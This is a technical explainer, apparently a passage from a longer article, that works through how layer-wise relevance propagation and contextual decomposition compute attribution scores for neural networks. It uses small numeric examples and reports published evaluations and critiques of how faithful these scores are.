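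Montavon and colleagues tested their rules on images of paired handwritten digits, using a network that had to detect a 0, 1, 2 or 3 next to a digit from 4 to 9. Expanding the whole network at once lost much of the relevance, while the squared-weight and pixel rules conserved all of it and produced no negative scores. The paper proves that these rules must behave this way in such a network, so the result is not evidence of faithfulness. Judging the heatmaps by eye, the researchers found that the original LRP rules gave sharper heatmaps than deep Taylor, with less relevance on irrelevant parts of the image, but needed different settings for different networks. The deep Taylor heatmaps looked similar across networks.

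### What the derivation assumes

The derivation relies on ReLU neurons, which are piecewise linear, so a first-order expansion is exact wherever a neuron is active. It also requires zero or negative biases, so that every neuron outputs zero when its inputs are zero. The neuron ReLU(x − 1) meets this condition. At x = 2, its nearest root is x = 1, and x receives a score of 1, equal to the output. But ReLU(x + 1) has no root among non-negative inputs, because it already outputs 1 at x = 0.

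For the digit experiments, Montavon et al. kept the biases from becoming positive during training. The ImageNet networks were already trained, so the researchers treated each positive bias in them as an extra neuron that can receive relevance. For example, when x = 2, ReLU(x + 1) outputs 3, and x receives 2 units of relevance and the bias receives 1.

Deeper networks need a stronger assumption. The relevance of h1 equals its activation because h1 feeds the output directly, but in lower layers a neuron's relevance also depends on the layers above. Montavon and colleagues assume that this relevance is roughly the neuron's activation times a positive factor, and that the factor stays constant between the input and the root. Samek and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that the factor depends on any single activation only through two nested sums, which dilute that activation's influence.

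We can check this by hand in the example network. Suppose x1 and x2 were neurons with further layers below them. Under the positive-only rule, x1 has an activation of 2 and a relevance of 3, so its factor is 1.5. As x1 falls towards 0 with x2 held at 1, the factor drops to 1. Summing over thousands of neurons may dilute such changes more than summing over two, but the argument does not bound the error.

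### The critique of Sixt and Landgraf

In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) worked out what the theory implies when followed exactly, without treating these factors as constants. They found that the implications depend on whether the roots move when the input changes.

If the roots stay fixed under small changes, the scores equal the network's gradient times the distance from the root. With a root at zero, this is gradient × input. The formula uses a single root for the whole input layer, so it doesn't cover cases where hidden neurons have different roots. In the example network, fixing the roots at (1, 1) for h1 and (0, 0) for h2 still gives scores of (3, 1). No single root could produce these scores, because x2 has a gradient of zero and the formula would always give it a score of zero.

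If the roots do move, they affect the relevance in lower layers. Under the positive-only rule, the root for h1 is (x2, x2), which shifts whenever x2 does. The full expression for the relevance of x1 is then 2·x1 − x2 near the input. The layer below would have to use the slopes of this expression to divide the relevance, and the slope of −1 for x2 comes entirely from the moving root. Deep Taylor decomposition hardly restricts how roots may move, so someone could pick roots that produce almost any slopes, and therefore almost any explanation. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that a theory that can be used to justify anything is insufficient. They contrast deep Taylor decomposition with Shapley values, which are the only scores that satisfy a certain set of four axioms.

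The example network allows a similar freedom even without a layer below. If inputs may be negative, (2, 2) is a valid root for h1 and (2, −2) for h2. The messages are then (0, 1) and (0, 3), which add up to the attribution (0, 4). This attribution conserves relevance and none of the messages is negative, but removing x2 alone doesn't change the output.

The third objection is that the roots can be too far from the input. A ReLU network divides its input space into linear regions, within which no ReLU switches on or off and the gradient stays the same. Sixt and Landgraf prove that a valid root must lie in the same region as the input. They calculated the roots for 1,000 random inputs to a network with three layers of ten neurons, random weights and no positive biases. For the γ rule with γ = 1, only 38.7% of the roots had the same gradient as the input, and none of the four rules tested reached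 100%. In 13.85% of cases, the network gave the same output at the root as at the input, so the difference between the two points could not explain the output.

Sixt and Landgraf did not train this network, since one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about trained networks. Sixt and Landgraf expect deeper networks to do worse, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth.

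Samek and colleagues give a possible answer in an earlier presentation. They expand a simplified relevance function, a single ReLU neuron multiplied by a constant, rather than the exact one. Any root on the boundary of that neuron's active region is then valid, whatever the rest of the network does. But this assumes that the multiplier stays constant all the way to the root, and there is reason to doubt that because roots can lie in other linear regions.

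The developers of deep Taylor decomposition do not seem to have published a direct reply. Researchers still use the framework. *AttnLRP* (2024), for example, derives rules for the attention layers of transformers from it. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) still describes LRP as supported by principled theory. But *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* states that the theoretical basis of LRP's properties and the reasons for its high faithfulness "remain insufficiently understood". Its first author, Alexander Binder, helped develop both LRP and deep Taylor decomposition.

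That paper instead proves limits on the size of the scores. If the output starts with a relevance of 1, the positive-only rule gives non-negative scores that add up to 1 at every layer, however large the weights are. With α = 2 and β = 1, the proven limit on the range of scores grows fourfold with each layer. These limits help to estimate how many altered copies of an image one must average over to get stable scores, but they don't establish that the scores are right.

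The critique removes one reason to trust LRP but does not show that its scores are wrong. A rule may work well even if its derivation fails, but evidence that it works then has to come from tests of the scores.

### Different rules at different depths

The original deep Taylor procedure used the positive-only rule in every layer except the first. Its developers later recommended a mixture of rules, as in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. Samek and colleagues explain the usual arrangement for image networks, which have two main kinds of layer. Each neuron in a convolutional layer takes input from a small patch of the layer below, while each neuron in a fully connected layer, usually near the output, takes input from the whole layer below.

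- They reserve the basic rule for the very top layers, if they use it at all, because it becomes noisy in deep networks.
- The ε rule, which dampens neurons with small totals, suits the fully connected layers and the topmost convolutional ones.
- In the lower convolutional layers, the γ or αβ rule favours positive contributions. With many such layers stacked up, it is hard to tell whether a single pixel helped or hurt, so these rules credit groups of pixels instead.
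- The first layer needs the squared-weight or pixel rule, because the γ and αβ rules assume non-negative inputs and pixel values may be negative after rescaling.

They also argue that the basic rule's root at zero, which is far from the actual input, can bring irrelevant factors into the explanation. The ε and γ rules use points closer to the input. With ε = 1, the comparison point for h1 is (1, 0.5), which isn't a true root because h1 still outputs 0.5 there. The ε rule loses that 0.5 of relevance.

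Closeness alone is a poor criterion for choosing a root, though. The closest root of h1 is (1.5, 1.5), which is also non-negative, but using it assigns half of h1's relevance to the input that lowers h1.

The experimental evidence for combining rules is mixed. Sarpong and Commey state that a combination gives more faithful results than any single rule, but Samek et al. report a counterexample. In a network that answers questions about pictures of simple objects, they used the positive-only rule throughout the image-processing part because earlier tests had ranked it above a combination of the αβ and ε rules. They also report that the ε rule works well for a text classifier. They suggest the positive-only rule as a first choice for an unfamiliar ReLU network, partly because it has no parameter to set.

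If a measure of explanation quality is available, they propose trying several combinations of rules and keeping the best. This is reasonable, but a good result on that measure is then no longer independent evidence for the chosen rules. Sixt and Landgraf quote different advice from the 2019 overview, which is to inspect the network's layers and "ask the human what kind of explanation is most understandable for him". Rules chosen this way may make an explanation more plausible without making it more faithful. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) calls for users to justify the rule they choose for each layer.

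*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) changes the network instead of the rule, rewriting the network as the difference between two parts that have only non-negative weights. For example, h1 equals max(x1, x2) − x2. The basic rule, with a tiny ε, then divides only positive contributions. But the same network can be split in many ways by adding the same term to both parts, so the method still depends on a choice that the network's output does not determine.

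### What the user must have and choose

LRP needs a network's weights and activations, so someone who can only send inputs to a commercial model and read its answers cannot use it. It also needs a description of how the layers connect, although the graph-based method in *Always Keep Your Promises* avoids writing that description by hand for each architecture.

The user must also choose which score to explain, usually the logit of the chosen class. The probability is a different target because it also depends on the logits of all the other classes. The user can also start from a weighted mixture of several outputs, and some variants subtract the relevance of the other classes.

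Each layer then needs a rule and, for the ε, γ and αβ rules, a parameter. The pixel rule also needs the smallest and largest possible pixel values. Layers that do more than add up weighted inputs need their own rules. For example, LSTM networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, multiply signals by "gates" with values between 0 and 1. Researchers have proposed giving all the relevance to the signal, splitting it equally between the signal and the gate, or dividing it in proportion to their values.

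Here deep Taylor decomposition does narrow the choice. A sigmoid gate is never exactly zero, so the product has a root only where the signal is zero. Changing the gate there has no effect, so the gate receives no relevance. Samek and colleagues report that experiments on standard LSTMs also favoured giving all the relevance to the signal. However, the expansion is accurate only for small signals. For example, the first-order term replaces tanh(2), which is about 0.96, with 2.

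For other activation functions, most versions of LRP pass a neuron's relevance through unchanged, as they do for ReLU. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* reports that this also works in practice for GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, but the derivation that is exact for ReLU is not exact for GELU.

Finally, the user must decide how to treat constant terms such as biases, since the choice can change the scores even for a single neuron. The same choice arises for normalization layers, which rescale activations. According to *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025), some methods spread the constant term evenly over the inputs of these layers, while others leave it out.

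## How does contextual decomposition compute its scores?

Contextual decomposition (CD) divides the activations during the forward pass, whereas LRP works backward from the output. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) introduced CD in *Beyond Word Importance* to score whole phrases in networks that classify text. In "used to be my favorite", for example, "used to be" reverses the meaning of "favorite", and separate scores for each word cannot show how the network combined them.

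### Two parts carried forward

The user first chooses a group of inputs, such as a phrase. CD then writes every activation in the network as a sum of two parts:

activation = β + γ.

The relevant part, β, is what the chosen inputs contribute by themselves. The irrelevant part, γ, is everything else, including interactions between the chosen inputs and the others. (These letters are unrelated to the parameters of LRP's αβ and γ rules.) At the input layer, the chosen inputs belong entirely to β and the others entirely to γ. CD carries both parts through each layer up to the logits, and the β part of a logit is the chosen group's score for that class.

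Weighted sums are easy to split, because the weights can multiply β and γ separately. In the example network, with x1 as the chosen input, the total at h1 is 2 from β plus −1 from γ, and the total at h2 is 2 from β plus 1 from γ. Operations that mix the parts are harder to split. ReLU turns 2 − 1 into 1, and it isn't obvious how much of that 1 belongs to x1. The same is true of tanh, the sigmoid and products of two activations. Biases are also a problem, because they belong to neither part.

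*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) states the general principle, which is to write the layer's output as a formula in β and γ, collect the terms that depend only on β into the new β, and put the remaining terms into the new γ. This works most naturally for products, which are central to the networks CD was made for.

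### Products of gates

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) keeps two lists of numbers as it goes through a sentence. The cell state c_t is its memory after word t, and the hidden state h_t is its output at that word. If the vector x_t represents word t, the equations are

f_t = sigmoid(W_f · x_t + V_f · h_{t−1} + b_f)
i_t = sigmoid(W_i · x_t + V_i · h_{t−1} + b_i)
o_t = sigmoid(W_o · x_t + V_o · h_{t−1} + b_o)
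g_t = tanh(W_g · x_t + V_g · h_{t−1} + b_g)
c_t = f_t · c_{t−1} + i_t · g_t
h_t = o_t · tanh(c_t),

where the products in the last two lines multiply the lists entry by entry. The forget gate f_t sets how much of the old memory survives, the input gate i_t sets how much of the new content g_t enters, and the output gate o_t sets how much of the memory appears in the hidden state. After the last word, a weighted sum turns the hidden state into one logit per class.

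These products let words affect one another. An earlier word can influence h_{t−1}, which in turn affects the gate that admits or blocks a later word. Suppose for now that each gate and g_t are already sums of three amounts, one from the phrase, one from the other words and one from the bias. The product i_t · g_t then expands into nine terms. Murdoch and colleagues assign to β the three terms that pair phrase with phrase, phrase with bias, and bias with phrase. Every term that involves other words goes to γ, along with the product of the two biases.

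In an example with invented numbers, the input gate for one entry is 0.9, with 0.3 from the phrase, 0.1 from other words and 0.5 from the bias. The new content is 0.6, with 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 from the same three sources, in that order. The gate times the new content is 0.54. β receives 0.3 · 0.4 + 0.3 · 0.1 + 0.5 · 0.4 = 0.35 of this, and γ receives the remaining 0.19.

The old memory c_{t−1} already has a β part and a γ part, so multiplying it by the three-part forget gate gives six terms. Two of these terms go to β, namely the old β times the phrase's part of the gate and the old β times the bias's part. Words after the phrase count as outside words, and the part of the forget gate that comes from outside words then moves some of the phrase's contribution from β to γ.

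Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, count 15 terms, of which β gets 5, and argue that this discards too much. In "The boys near the car greet", the subject alone determines the verb's form, but the words in between determine when the network should use that information. They therefore let β keep the phrase's content when outside words act on it through a gate, but not outside content that passes through the phrase's part of a gate. They also give β the product of the two biases while the network is processing the phrase. In the invented example, this raises β from 0.35 to 0.44 and lowers γ from 0.19 to 0.10, leaving the total at 0.54.

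Murdoch and colleagues do not split the output gate, because splitting it did not improve their results. They split only tanh(c_t) and multiply each part by the full gate. But the output gate depends on every word so far, so words outside the phrase also affect the phrase's β. Jumelet and colleagues split this gate too.

### Averaging over orderings

Splitting a gate into those three amounts requires dividing the output of a curved function among its input terms. An obvious way is to add the terms one at a time and credit each with the change it makes, but the credit then depends on the order. With tanh and the terms 2 and 1, whichever term is added first gets most of the credit. Adding the 2 first raises tanh from 0 to 0.96, and adding the 1 then raises it only to 0.995, because the curve has nearly levelled off. In the opposite order, the 1 gets 0.76 and the 2 gets 0.23.

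A phrase, its context and the current word have no natural order here, so Murdoch and colleagues average over all orderings. With two terms, the share of the first is

L(y1) = ½ · [tanh(y1) − tanh(0)] + ½ · [tanh(y1 + y2) − tanh(y2)].

In the example, the 2 gets 0.60 and the 1 gets 0.40. Each activation function in the decomposition takes a sum of at most four terms, so there are at most 24 orderings to average.

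The average is the term's Shapley value within that single function. CD then combines these calculations across the whole network. Kersten, Jumelet and colleagues (2021), in *Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method*, therefore describe CD as a practical way to approximate Shapley values for the words of a sentence. Calculating those values directly from the definition would require running the network on every subset of words, which is over a million runs for a 20-word sentence.

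The sigmoid outputs 0.5 at zero, and the differences in the formula account only for the change from 0.5. The shares therefore add up to the gate's value only if some term also receives the initial 0.5, and the bias is the natural choice.

Murdoch and colleagues also got better results when they always added the bias first. Jumelet and colleagues object that this makes the bias's share independent of the size of the other terms and tends to make that share larger. They use all orderings instead, a change they made after reviewers had read their paper.

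Their appendix shows how much this detail can matter. In one test, they gave a language model, which predicts the next word, short sentences such as "The boy greets". They kept only the subject's contribution, leaving out every interaction with a gate's bias, and checked whether the correct form of the verb still scored higher than the wrong one. For singular subjects, it did in 7.7% of sentences when the bias came first and in 69.7% when they averaged over all orderings. Looking only at the subject's own contribution could therefore give opposite impressions, but their main conclusion, that the model treats the singular as its default, held under both versions.

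### Rules for other networks

LSTMs have sigmoid and tanh functions, while most image networks have ReLUs, convolutional layers and pooling layers. *Explaining Character-Aware Neural Networks for Word-Level Prediction* (Godin, Demuynck and colleagues, 2018) extends CD to convolutional networks that process words letter by letter. It keeps the averaging rule for ReLU and counts the bias's share as part of γ. In a max-pooling layer, which passes on only the largest of several activations, the method finds the position with the largest full activation and carries forward that position's β and γ. Taking the largest β and the largest γ separately could combine parts of two different activations, and their sum would no longer match the layer's output.

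Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions*, had begun with a similar extension, but it performed poorly on deep ImageNet networks. They kept the max-pooling rule and changed the other two. In convolutional and fully connected layers, the parts now share the bias in proportion to the absolute size of their contributions:

β_new = Wβ + |Wβ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|) · b
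γ_new = Wγ + |Wγ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|) · b.

Each neuron gets its own split. If a neuron receives 2 from β and 1 from γ and has a bias of 3, then β takes two thirds of the bias and rises to 4, while γ rises to 2. At a ReLU, the new rule applies the function to β alone and leaves the remainder to γ:

β_new = ReLU(β)
γ_new = ReLU(β + γ) − ReLU(β).

The methods score x differently in the neuron ReLU(x − 1), which outputs 1 at x = 2. The new rules assign the whole bias of −1 to x, so x scores 1. Godin and colleagues' version gives x a score of 1.5 and puts −0.5 into γ. The basic LRP rule, with the bias in the denominator, gives x a score of 2.

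The evidence for the two changes comes from heatmaps for VGG-16. Singh and colleagues report that sharing the bias made the maps less noisy, and that the new ReLU rule prevented unrealistically large scores in areas that should not have influenced the decision. With both changes, the maps looked sensible. The changes made little difference on smaller networks for handwritten digits and film reviews.

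Absurdly large scores are a fair reason to distrust a rule. But people judged which areas should not matter, so the comparison shows that the new rules are more plausible, but not whether they are faithful.

The newer rules do not improve the scores for every network, either. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) compared word scores from several methods with the weights of a simple linear model trained on the same film reviews. For an LSTM, the correlation with those weights was 0.62 for the original CD and 0.25 for the later version. For BERT, a transformer, it was 0.23 for the original and 0.31 for the later version. A linear model's weights are only a rough guide to what another network does, so small differences mean little, but the drop on the LSTM is large.

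Part of that drop may come from applying the later version's activation rule to sigmoids. Jin and colleagues describe that version as applying every activation function to β alone, so a sigmoid would credit a phrase with 0.5 even where its β is zero. Singh, Ha and Yu (2021), in *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*, give the new rule only for ReLU and refer readers to the original averaging rule for sigmoid and tanh.

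### The example network again

The example network has no biases, so only the ReLU step needs a rule. The table shows how β and γ change through the network under both versions.

| Rule | Chosen inputs | h1 (β, γ) | h2 (β, γ) | Output (β, γ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU of β alone | x1 | 2, −1 | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| ReLU of β alone | x2 | 0, 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 |
| ReLU of β alone | x1 and x2 | 1, 0 | 3, 0 | 4, 0 |
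| Averaging | x1 | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, 1 | 3.5, 0.5 |
| Averaging | x2 | −0.5, 1.5 | 1, 2 | 0.5, 3.5 |

Under the ReLU rule, x1 scores 4, x2 scores 1 and the pair scores 4. The interaction between the two inputs is the pair's score minus the sum of the separate scores, which is −1. It comes from h1, where x2 lowers the activation from 2 to 1 when x1 is present but leaves it at 0 when x1 is absent, because a ReLU cannot output a negative value.

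The scores 4 and 1 are also the network's outputs at (2, 0) and (0, 1). They match because, in a ReLU network without biases or max-pooling, the ReLU rule puts β through the same calculations the network would perform if all other inputs were zero. So β is the output for the chosen inputs alone, and the remainder, γ, is the leave-one-out score of all the other inputs as a group. For x1, γ is 0, so removing x2 doesn't change the output.

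For such a network, one could run the network on only the chosen inputs instead of using CD. In their supplement, Singh and colleagues compare CD with this simpler method, which they call build-up, on VGG-16. The activations look similar in early layers and diverge in later ones. One reason is that biases still act in every part of the network when most of an image is blank, whereas CD gives β a share of a bias only where the chosen patch contributes something. That refinement is sensible, but the simpler method can perform about as well. On the film-review LSTM, Jin and colleagues got a correlation of 0.68 by feeding each word to the network alone, slightly above the original CD's 0.62.

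The averaging rule gives x1 a score of 3.5 and x2 a score of 0.5, which add up to the output of 4. Each score includes half of the interaction of −1. Each also lies halfway between what the input produces alone (4 for x1 and 1 for x2) and how much the output falls when that input is removed (3 and 0). LRP's γ rule gave the same scores at γ = 0.5, and they equal the Shapley values for the whole network.

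Neither rule is wrong about this network. The score of 1 shows what x2 would do by itself, but it would mislead someone who used it to predict the effect of removing x2, because removing x2 changes nothing.

### Is the decomposition exact?

Murdoch and colleagues write that CD computes "an exact decomposition" of the output, and Hsu and colleagues say their equations for transformers have "no approximations". This is correct in one sense, because β and γ add up to the activation at every step and therefore to the network's real logit at the end.

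That sum doesn't show whether the split is right, because γ is defined as what remains after subtracting β. In the example network, one could set x1's contribution to 100 and γ to −96, and the two would still add up to 4.

Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, measured how closely the two parts add up to the full value in an LSTM language model with 400 units. At the logits, the average error was below one part in 100,000. They note that this figure does not capture errors in how CD divides credit between the phrase and its interactions with other words, and they call the decomposition an approximation. Godin and colleagues make the same distinction, calling the total exact and the division into β and γ approximate.

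The literature is less clear about what the averaging rule is meant to approximate. If the target is the Shapley values, the rule matches them exactly in the example network only because the output adds h1 and h2. Suppose instead that h1 and h2 feed one more neuron, ReLU(4 · h1 − h2), which outputs 1 at the same input. Averaging layer by layer then gives x1 a score of 2.5 and x2 a score of −1.5, while the Shapley values for the whole network are 3.5 and −2.5. Both pairs add up to 1, so checking the sum would not reveal that each score is off by 1.

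β could also be meant to measure what the phrase "solely" contributes, to use Murdoch and colleagues' word. Jin and colleagues argue that such a score should stay the same when other words replace the rest of the sentence, and they show that both versions of CD fail this test. The averaging rule uses γ in its formula, and in the example network the score of x1 rises from 3.5 to 4 if x2 changes from 1 to 0. The bias-sharing rule also uses γ. In the neuron with contributions of 2 and 1 and a bias of 3, β was 4. If the outside contribution grows from 1 to 2, the phrase's share of the bias shrinks to a half and β falls to 3.5, although the phrase has not changed. Max-pooling also makes β depend on the outside inputs, because they help determine which position is selected.

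As a repair, Jin and colleagues replace the neighbouring words with samples from a language model and average over the results. For an activation function σ with total input h, their rule is

β_new = average of [σ(h) − σ(h − β)],

where h varies with the sampled words. In their main experiments they drew 20 samples for the 10 words next to the phrase. The score then depends less on the particular sentence and more on the language model that supplies the replacements.

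The ReLU rule passes this test when there are no biases or pooling layers, because it doesn't use γ. But more than one rule can meet the requirement that β depend only on the phrase. ReLU(β + γ) equals ReLU(β) plus a remainder, but it also equals twice ReLU(β) plus a different remainder, and in both cases the first term depends only on β. The general principle of Hsu and colleagues therefore leaves a choice open, much as conservation did for LRP, and they describe their bias-sharing rule as a heuristic adjustment. One can still defend a particular choice by saying which question it answers, as with the ReLU rule in the example network. For a deep network with biases, pooling or gates, nobody has shown that β equals any independently defined quantity, so its faithfulness has to be tested by experiment.

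### One forward pass per group

According to Singh and colleagues, one run of CD takes about as much computation as an ordinary forward pass. Each run scores a single group, so a sentence of 20 words needs 20 runs to score every word and 210 to score every unbroken phrase. LRP scores all 20 words in one backward pass, and its word scores can be added to score a phrase, but that sum can't capture an interaction between the words.

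CD has an advantage over LRP when there are many outputs to explain. LRP needs a new backward pass for each logit, whereas CD computes β for all the logits at once, so a single run scores the chosen phrase for every class. This suits language models such as those of Kersten and colleagues, which have vocabularies of 50,000 words.

The main obstacle for images is the number of possible groups. Singh and colleagues started from patches of VGG-16's input instead of single pixels to save computation. But even 20 patches can be combined in more than a million ways, far too many to score, so using CD on groups also requires a way to choose which ones to try.

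## What does contextual decomposition reveal about inputs acting together?

Negation is a simple case of words acting together: "good" is positive, but "not good" is negative.

### The interaction score

Murdoch and colleagues measure such effects with the same subtraction that gave −1 for the example network:

interaction(A, B) = score(A and B) − score(A) − score(B).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "good" scores 2, "not" scores −0.5 and "not good" scores −1.5. The interaction is the phrase's score minus the scores of its two words, or −1.5 − 2 − (−0.5) = −3. If the words' scores added up, the phrase would score 1.5 and the interaction would be zero. The interaction is always zero for LRP and other methods that score a phrase by adding up the scores of its words.

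The result also depends on how one scores the parts, as the example network shows.

| Method | x1 | x2 | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CD, ReLU of β alone | 4 | 1 | 4 | −1 |
| CD, averaging | 3.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

The ReLU rule scores each input alone, so the scores add up to more than the whole. Leave-one-out scores each input with the other present, so the scores add up to less than the whole and the interaction changes sign. The averaging rule gives scores halfway between these, so the interaction is zero.

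The original CD uses the averaging rule but can still find interactions in an LSTM, because a phrase's β includes gate products between its words that no single word's β includes.

### Tests on film and Yelp reviews

Murdoch and colleagues trained one LSTM on film reviews and another on Yelp business reviews. They first compared each method's word scores with the weights of a logistic regression, a simple model that gives each word a fixed weight. The table shows the correlations. Cell decomposition, an earlier LSTM method by Murdoch, gives one score per word.

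| Method | Film reviews | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|
| CD | 0.758 | 0.520 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.724 | 0.471 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.510 | 0.358 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.490 | 0.560 |
| Gradient × input | 0.375 | 0.336 |

The paper describes the weights of an accurate logistic regression as a "gold standard" for interpretability, but those weights belong to a different model from the LSTM. A method that ignored the LSTM and returned those weights would get a correlation of 1. The LSTM classified 87.2% of film reviews correctly, against 83.2% for the logistic regression, so the two models must work somewhat differently, and a faithful attribution should reflect the difference. A very low correlation is still a warning sign, since both models have learned which words tend to be positive, but a gap as small as 0.758 against 0.724 is little evidence of which method is more faithful.

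On the film-review LSTM that Jin and colleagues used, the order was different, with leave-one-out at 0.65 and CD at 0.62.

The second test used phrases whose sentiment differed from that of the whole review, such as a positive clause in a negative review. Murdoch and colleagues picked phrases that made up between one and two thirds of a film review, using human sentiment labels for each phrase. They then measured how well the scores separated positive phrases from negative ones, on a scale where 1 means the two groups don't overlap. CD reached 0.74, gradient × input 0.61, leave-one-out 0.58, integrated gradients 0.33 and cell decomposition 0. Integrated gradients gave negative scores to 87% of the positive phrases.

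This is a large advantage for CD, but methods score well on this test by reporting what a phrase would mean by itself. Leave-one-out instead measures the effect of removing a word. As Jin and colleagues point out, it gives "interesting" a negative score in "not interesting" because the sentence becomes less negative without that word. That score correctly describes the effect of removing the word, but it counts as a mistake on the test.

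To test negation, Murdoch and colleagues searched the film reviews for short phrases with "not", "lacks" or one of nine other negating words near the start. CD's interaction scores clearly separated phrases like "isn't a bad film", where negation makes the phrase positive, from phrases like "isn't very interesting". Both kinds scored towards the extremes of the range for short phrases in general. With leave-one-out, the scores for the two kinds overlapped noticeably around zero. This is better evidence than the word correlations, because an LSTM that handles negation has to combine the words, and CD detects that combination. The labels only indicate which sign the interaction should have, so the test cannot confirm its size.

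### Growing groups one input at a time

Singh and colleagues introduced agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD) to choose which groups of inputs to score. ACD builds up the groups step by step and arranges them in a tree.

1. Score every word or image patch by itself and rank them.
2. Add the top-ranked groups to the tree.
3. Extend each of these groups by one neighbouring word or patch, and rank the larger group by how much the extension raised the score.
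4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the tree covers the whole sentence. For images, stop after a fixed number of rounds and merge whatever groups remain.

Singh and colleagues call the quantity in step 3 an interaction score, but their pseudocode subtracts only the score of the smaller group, not the score of the added input. In the example network, with the ReLU rule, adding x2 to x1 gives a score of 4 − 4 = 0, while adding x1 to x2 gives 4 − 1 = 3. The interaction in Murdoch's sense is 4 − 4 − 1 = −1 in either order. Even in a network with no interactions, ACD would build groups by adding the highest-scoring neighbours first.

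The tree can still show where a prediction goes wrong. In one negative film review that the LSTM classified as positive, ACD correctly scored the phrase "a great ensemble cast" as positive and "n't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary" as negative. The total became positive only when the two phrases merged, which suggests the LSTM processed each phrase correctly but combined them wrongly.

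Singh and colleagues also asked eleven graduate students who had taken a machine learning class to use explanations of two networks' predictions to judge which network was more accurate. The weaker network was a copy of the stronger one with some of its weights shuffled. Each question included one prediction that only the stronger network got right and one that only the weaker network got right, so the students could not choose by counting mistakes.

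On film reviews, only ACD and plain CD did better than guessing. ACD's lead over integrated gradients and occlusion was statistically significant, but its lead over plain CD was not. On handwritten digits, all the methods did about equally well. On ImageNet photographs, only ACD beat guessing, but the p-values for its lead over the other methods were between 0.07 and 0.15, above the usual threshold of 0.05. With three questions per student, each method had only 33 answers on each dataset, so the ImageNet result is inconclusive. The later overview by Singh and colleagues says that ACD "substantially outperforms" the earlier methods on ImageNet but leaves out the p-values.

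The students also ranked the explanations by how much each made them trust the network, a measure of plausibility rather than faithfulness. ACD came first on film reviews and ImageNet, averaging 3.5 out of 4 on ImageNet.

The last experiment used adversarial attacks, which alter an image slightly to make a network misclassify it. Singh and colleagues ranked the pixels of handwritten digits by the order in which they joined the tree, then compared the rankings before and after each of five attacks. The correlations were between 0.59 and 0.76 for ACD, and between 0.13 and 0.26 when the same algorithm used occlusion scores. Singh and colleagues conclude that ACD captures fundamental features of the image and ignores noise. But the attacks changed the network's answer, so its computation changed too, and a faithful explanation should show that change. A high correlation doesn't establish faithfulness,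 because a method that always ranked the pixels in the same order would have a correlation of 1.

### Defaults and grammar in language models

CD can also separate the influence of words from that of a network's biases. Jumelet and colleagues developed generalised contextual decomposition, in which the user chooses the interactions that count towards β. They applied it to an LSTM language model trained on Wikipedia to find out why it scores "greet" above "greets" after "The boys near the car". The table shows the percentage of cases in which the correct form still scored higher when they kept only one part of each verb's logit.

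| Sentences | Whole network | Subject only | Gate biases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, singular subject | 100 | 73.3 | 97.3 |
| Short, plural subject | 100 | 100 | 32.7 |
| Singular subject, then a plural noun | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 |
| Plural subject, then a singular noun | 92.0 | 100 | 0 |

The gate biases alone nearly always favour the singular verb, while a plural subject is enough by itself to produce a plural verb. Jumelet and colleagues therefore call the singular the network's default. Word frequency does not explain this default, because the plural forms of these verbs were over five times as common in the training text.

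The subject-only figure for short singular sentences is less reliable than the others, because it rises from 73.3% to 100% if CD always adds the bias first.

The same model also had a masculine default. It ranked "he" above "she" as the next pronoun in only 1.2% of cases when a sentence mentioned two people who were clearly women, but in 84.6% when both people had jobs stereotyped as female, such as nurse or housekeeper. The model's outputs show this without CD. CD adds the explanation that the default is built into the gate biases as well as the final layer. Changing those biases and rerunning the model would test this directly.

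Saphra and Lopez used interactions to look for grammar in another LSTM. They took the β part of the hidden state for two words together, subtracted the β part for each word, and divided the size of the difference by the size of the joint β part. This measure generally fell as the number of grammatical links between the words grew, even among pairs the same number of positions apart. In "Socrates asked the student trick questions", for example, "trick" is one link from "questions" but four from "the". Any error in how CD divides credit between words and their context also affects this measure.

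### When a word's score depends on its neighbours

Jin and colleagues criticize CD because its scores depend on context, which is a particular problem for interactions. Subtracting the parts' scores from the whole's score isolates the effect of combining the parts only if each part's score doesn't depend on the other part. Under the averaging rule, each score does depend on the other part, which is why the interaction in the example network was 0.

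Jin and colleagues add sampled neighbours to CD and also use them in a simpler method, called sampling and occlusion, which needs no decomposition. To score "very" in "The film is very interesting", it samples new neighbours for "very", runs the network with and without "very", and averages the differences in output. The table shows how well each method's phrase scores correlate with people's sentiment labels for phrases in film reviews. GradSHAP, which is related to integrated gradients, scores a phrase by adding up the scores of its words.

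| Method | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| CD, original | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| CD, later version | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| GradSHAP | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| CD with sampling | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Sampling and occlusion | 0.56 | 0.66 |

Sampling clearly improves CD on this measure. But on BERT, GradSHAP matches CD with sampling even though it cannot represent interactions. Correlation with phrase labels is therefore a poor test of whether a method captures interactions.

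Whether context dependence is a fault depends on what the user wants to know. Averaging over many contexts shows a phrase's usual effect in the network, and Jin and colleagues accept that this makes their scores closer to a global explanation of the model. Someone who wants to know why the network misread a particular sentence may prefer a score that depends on that sentence.

### Interactions from LRP

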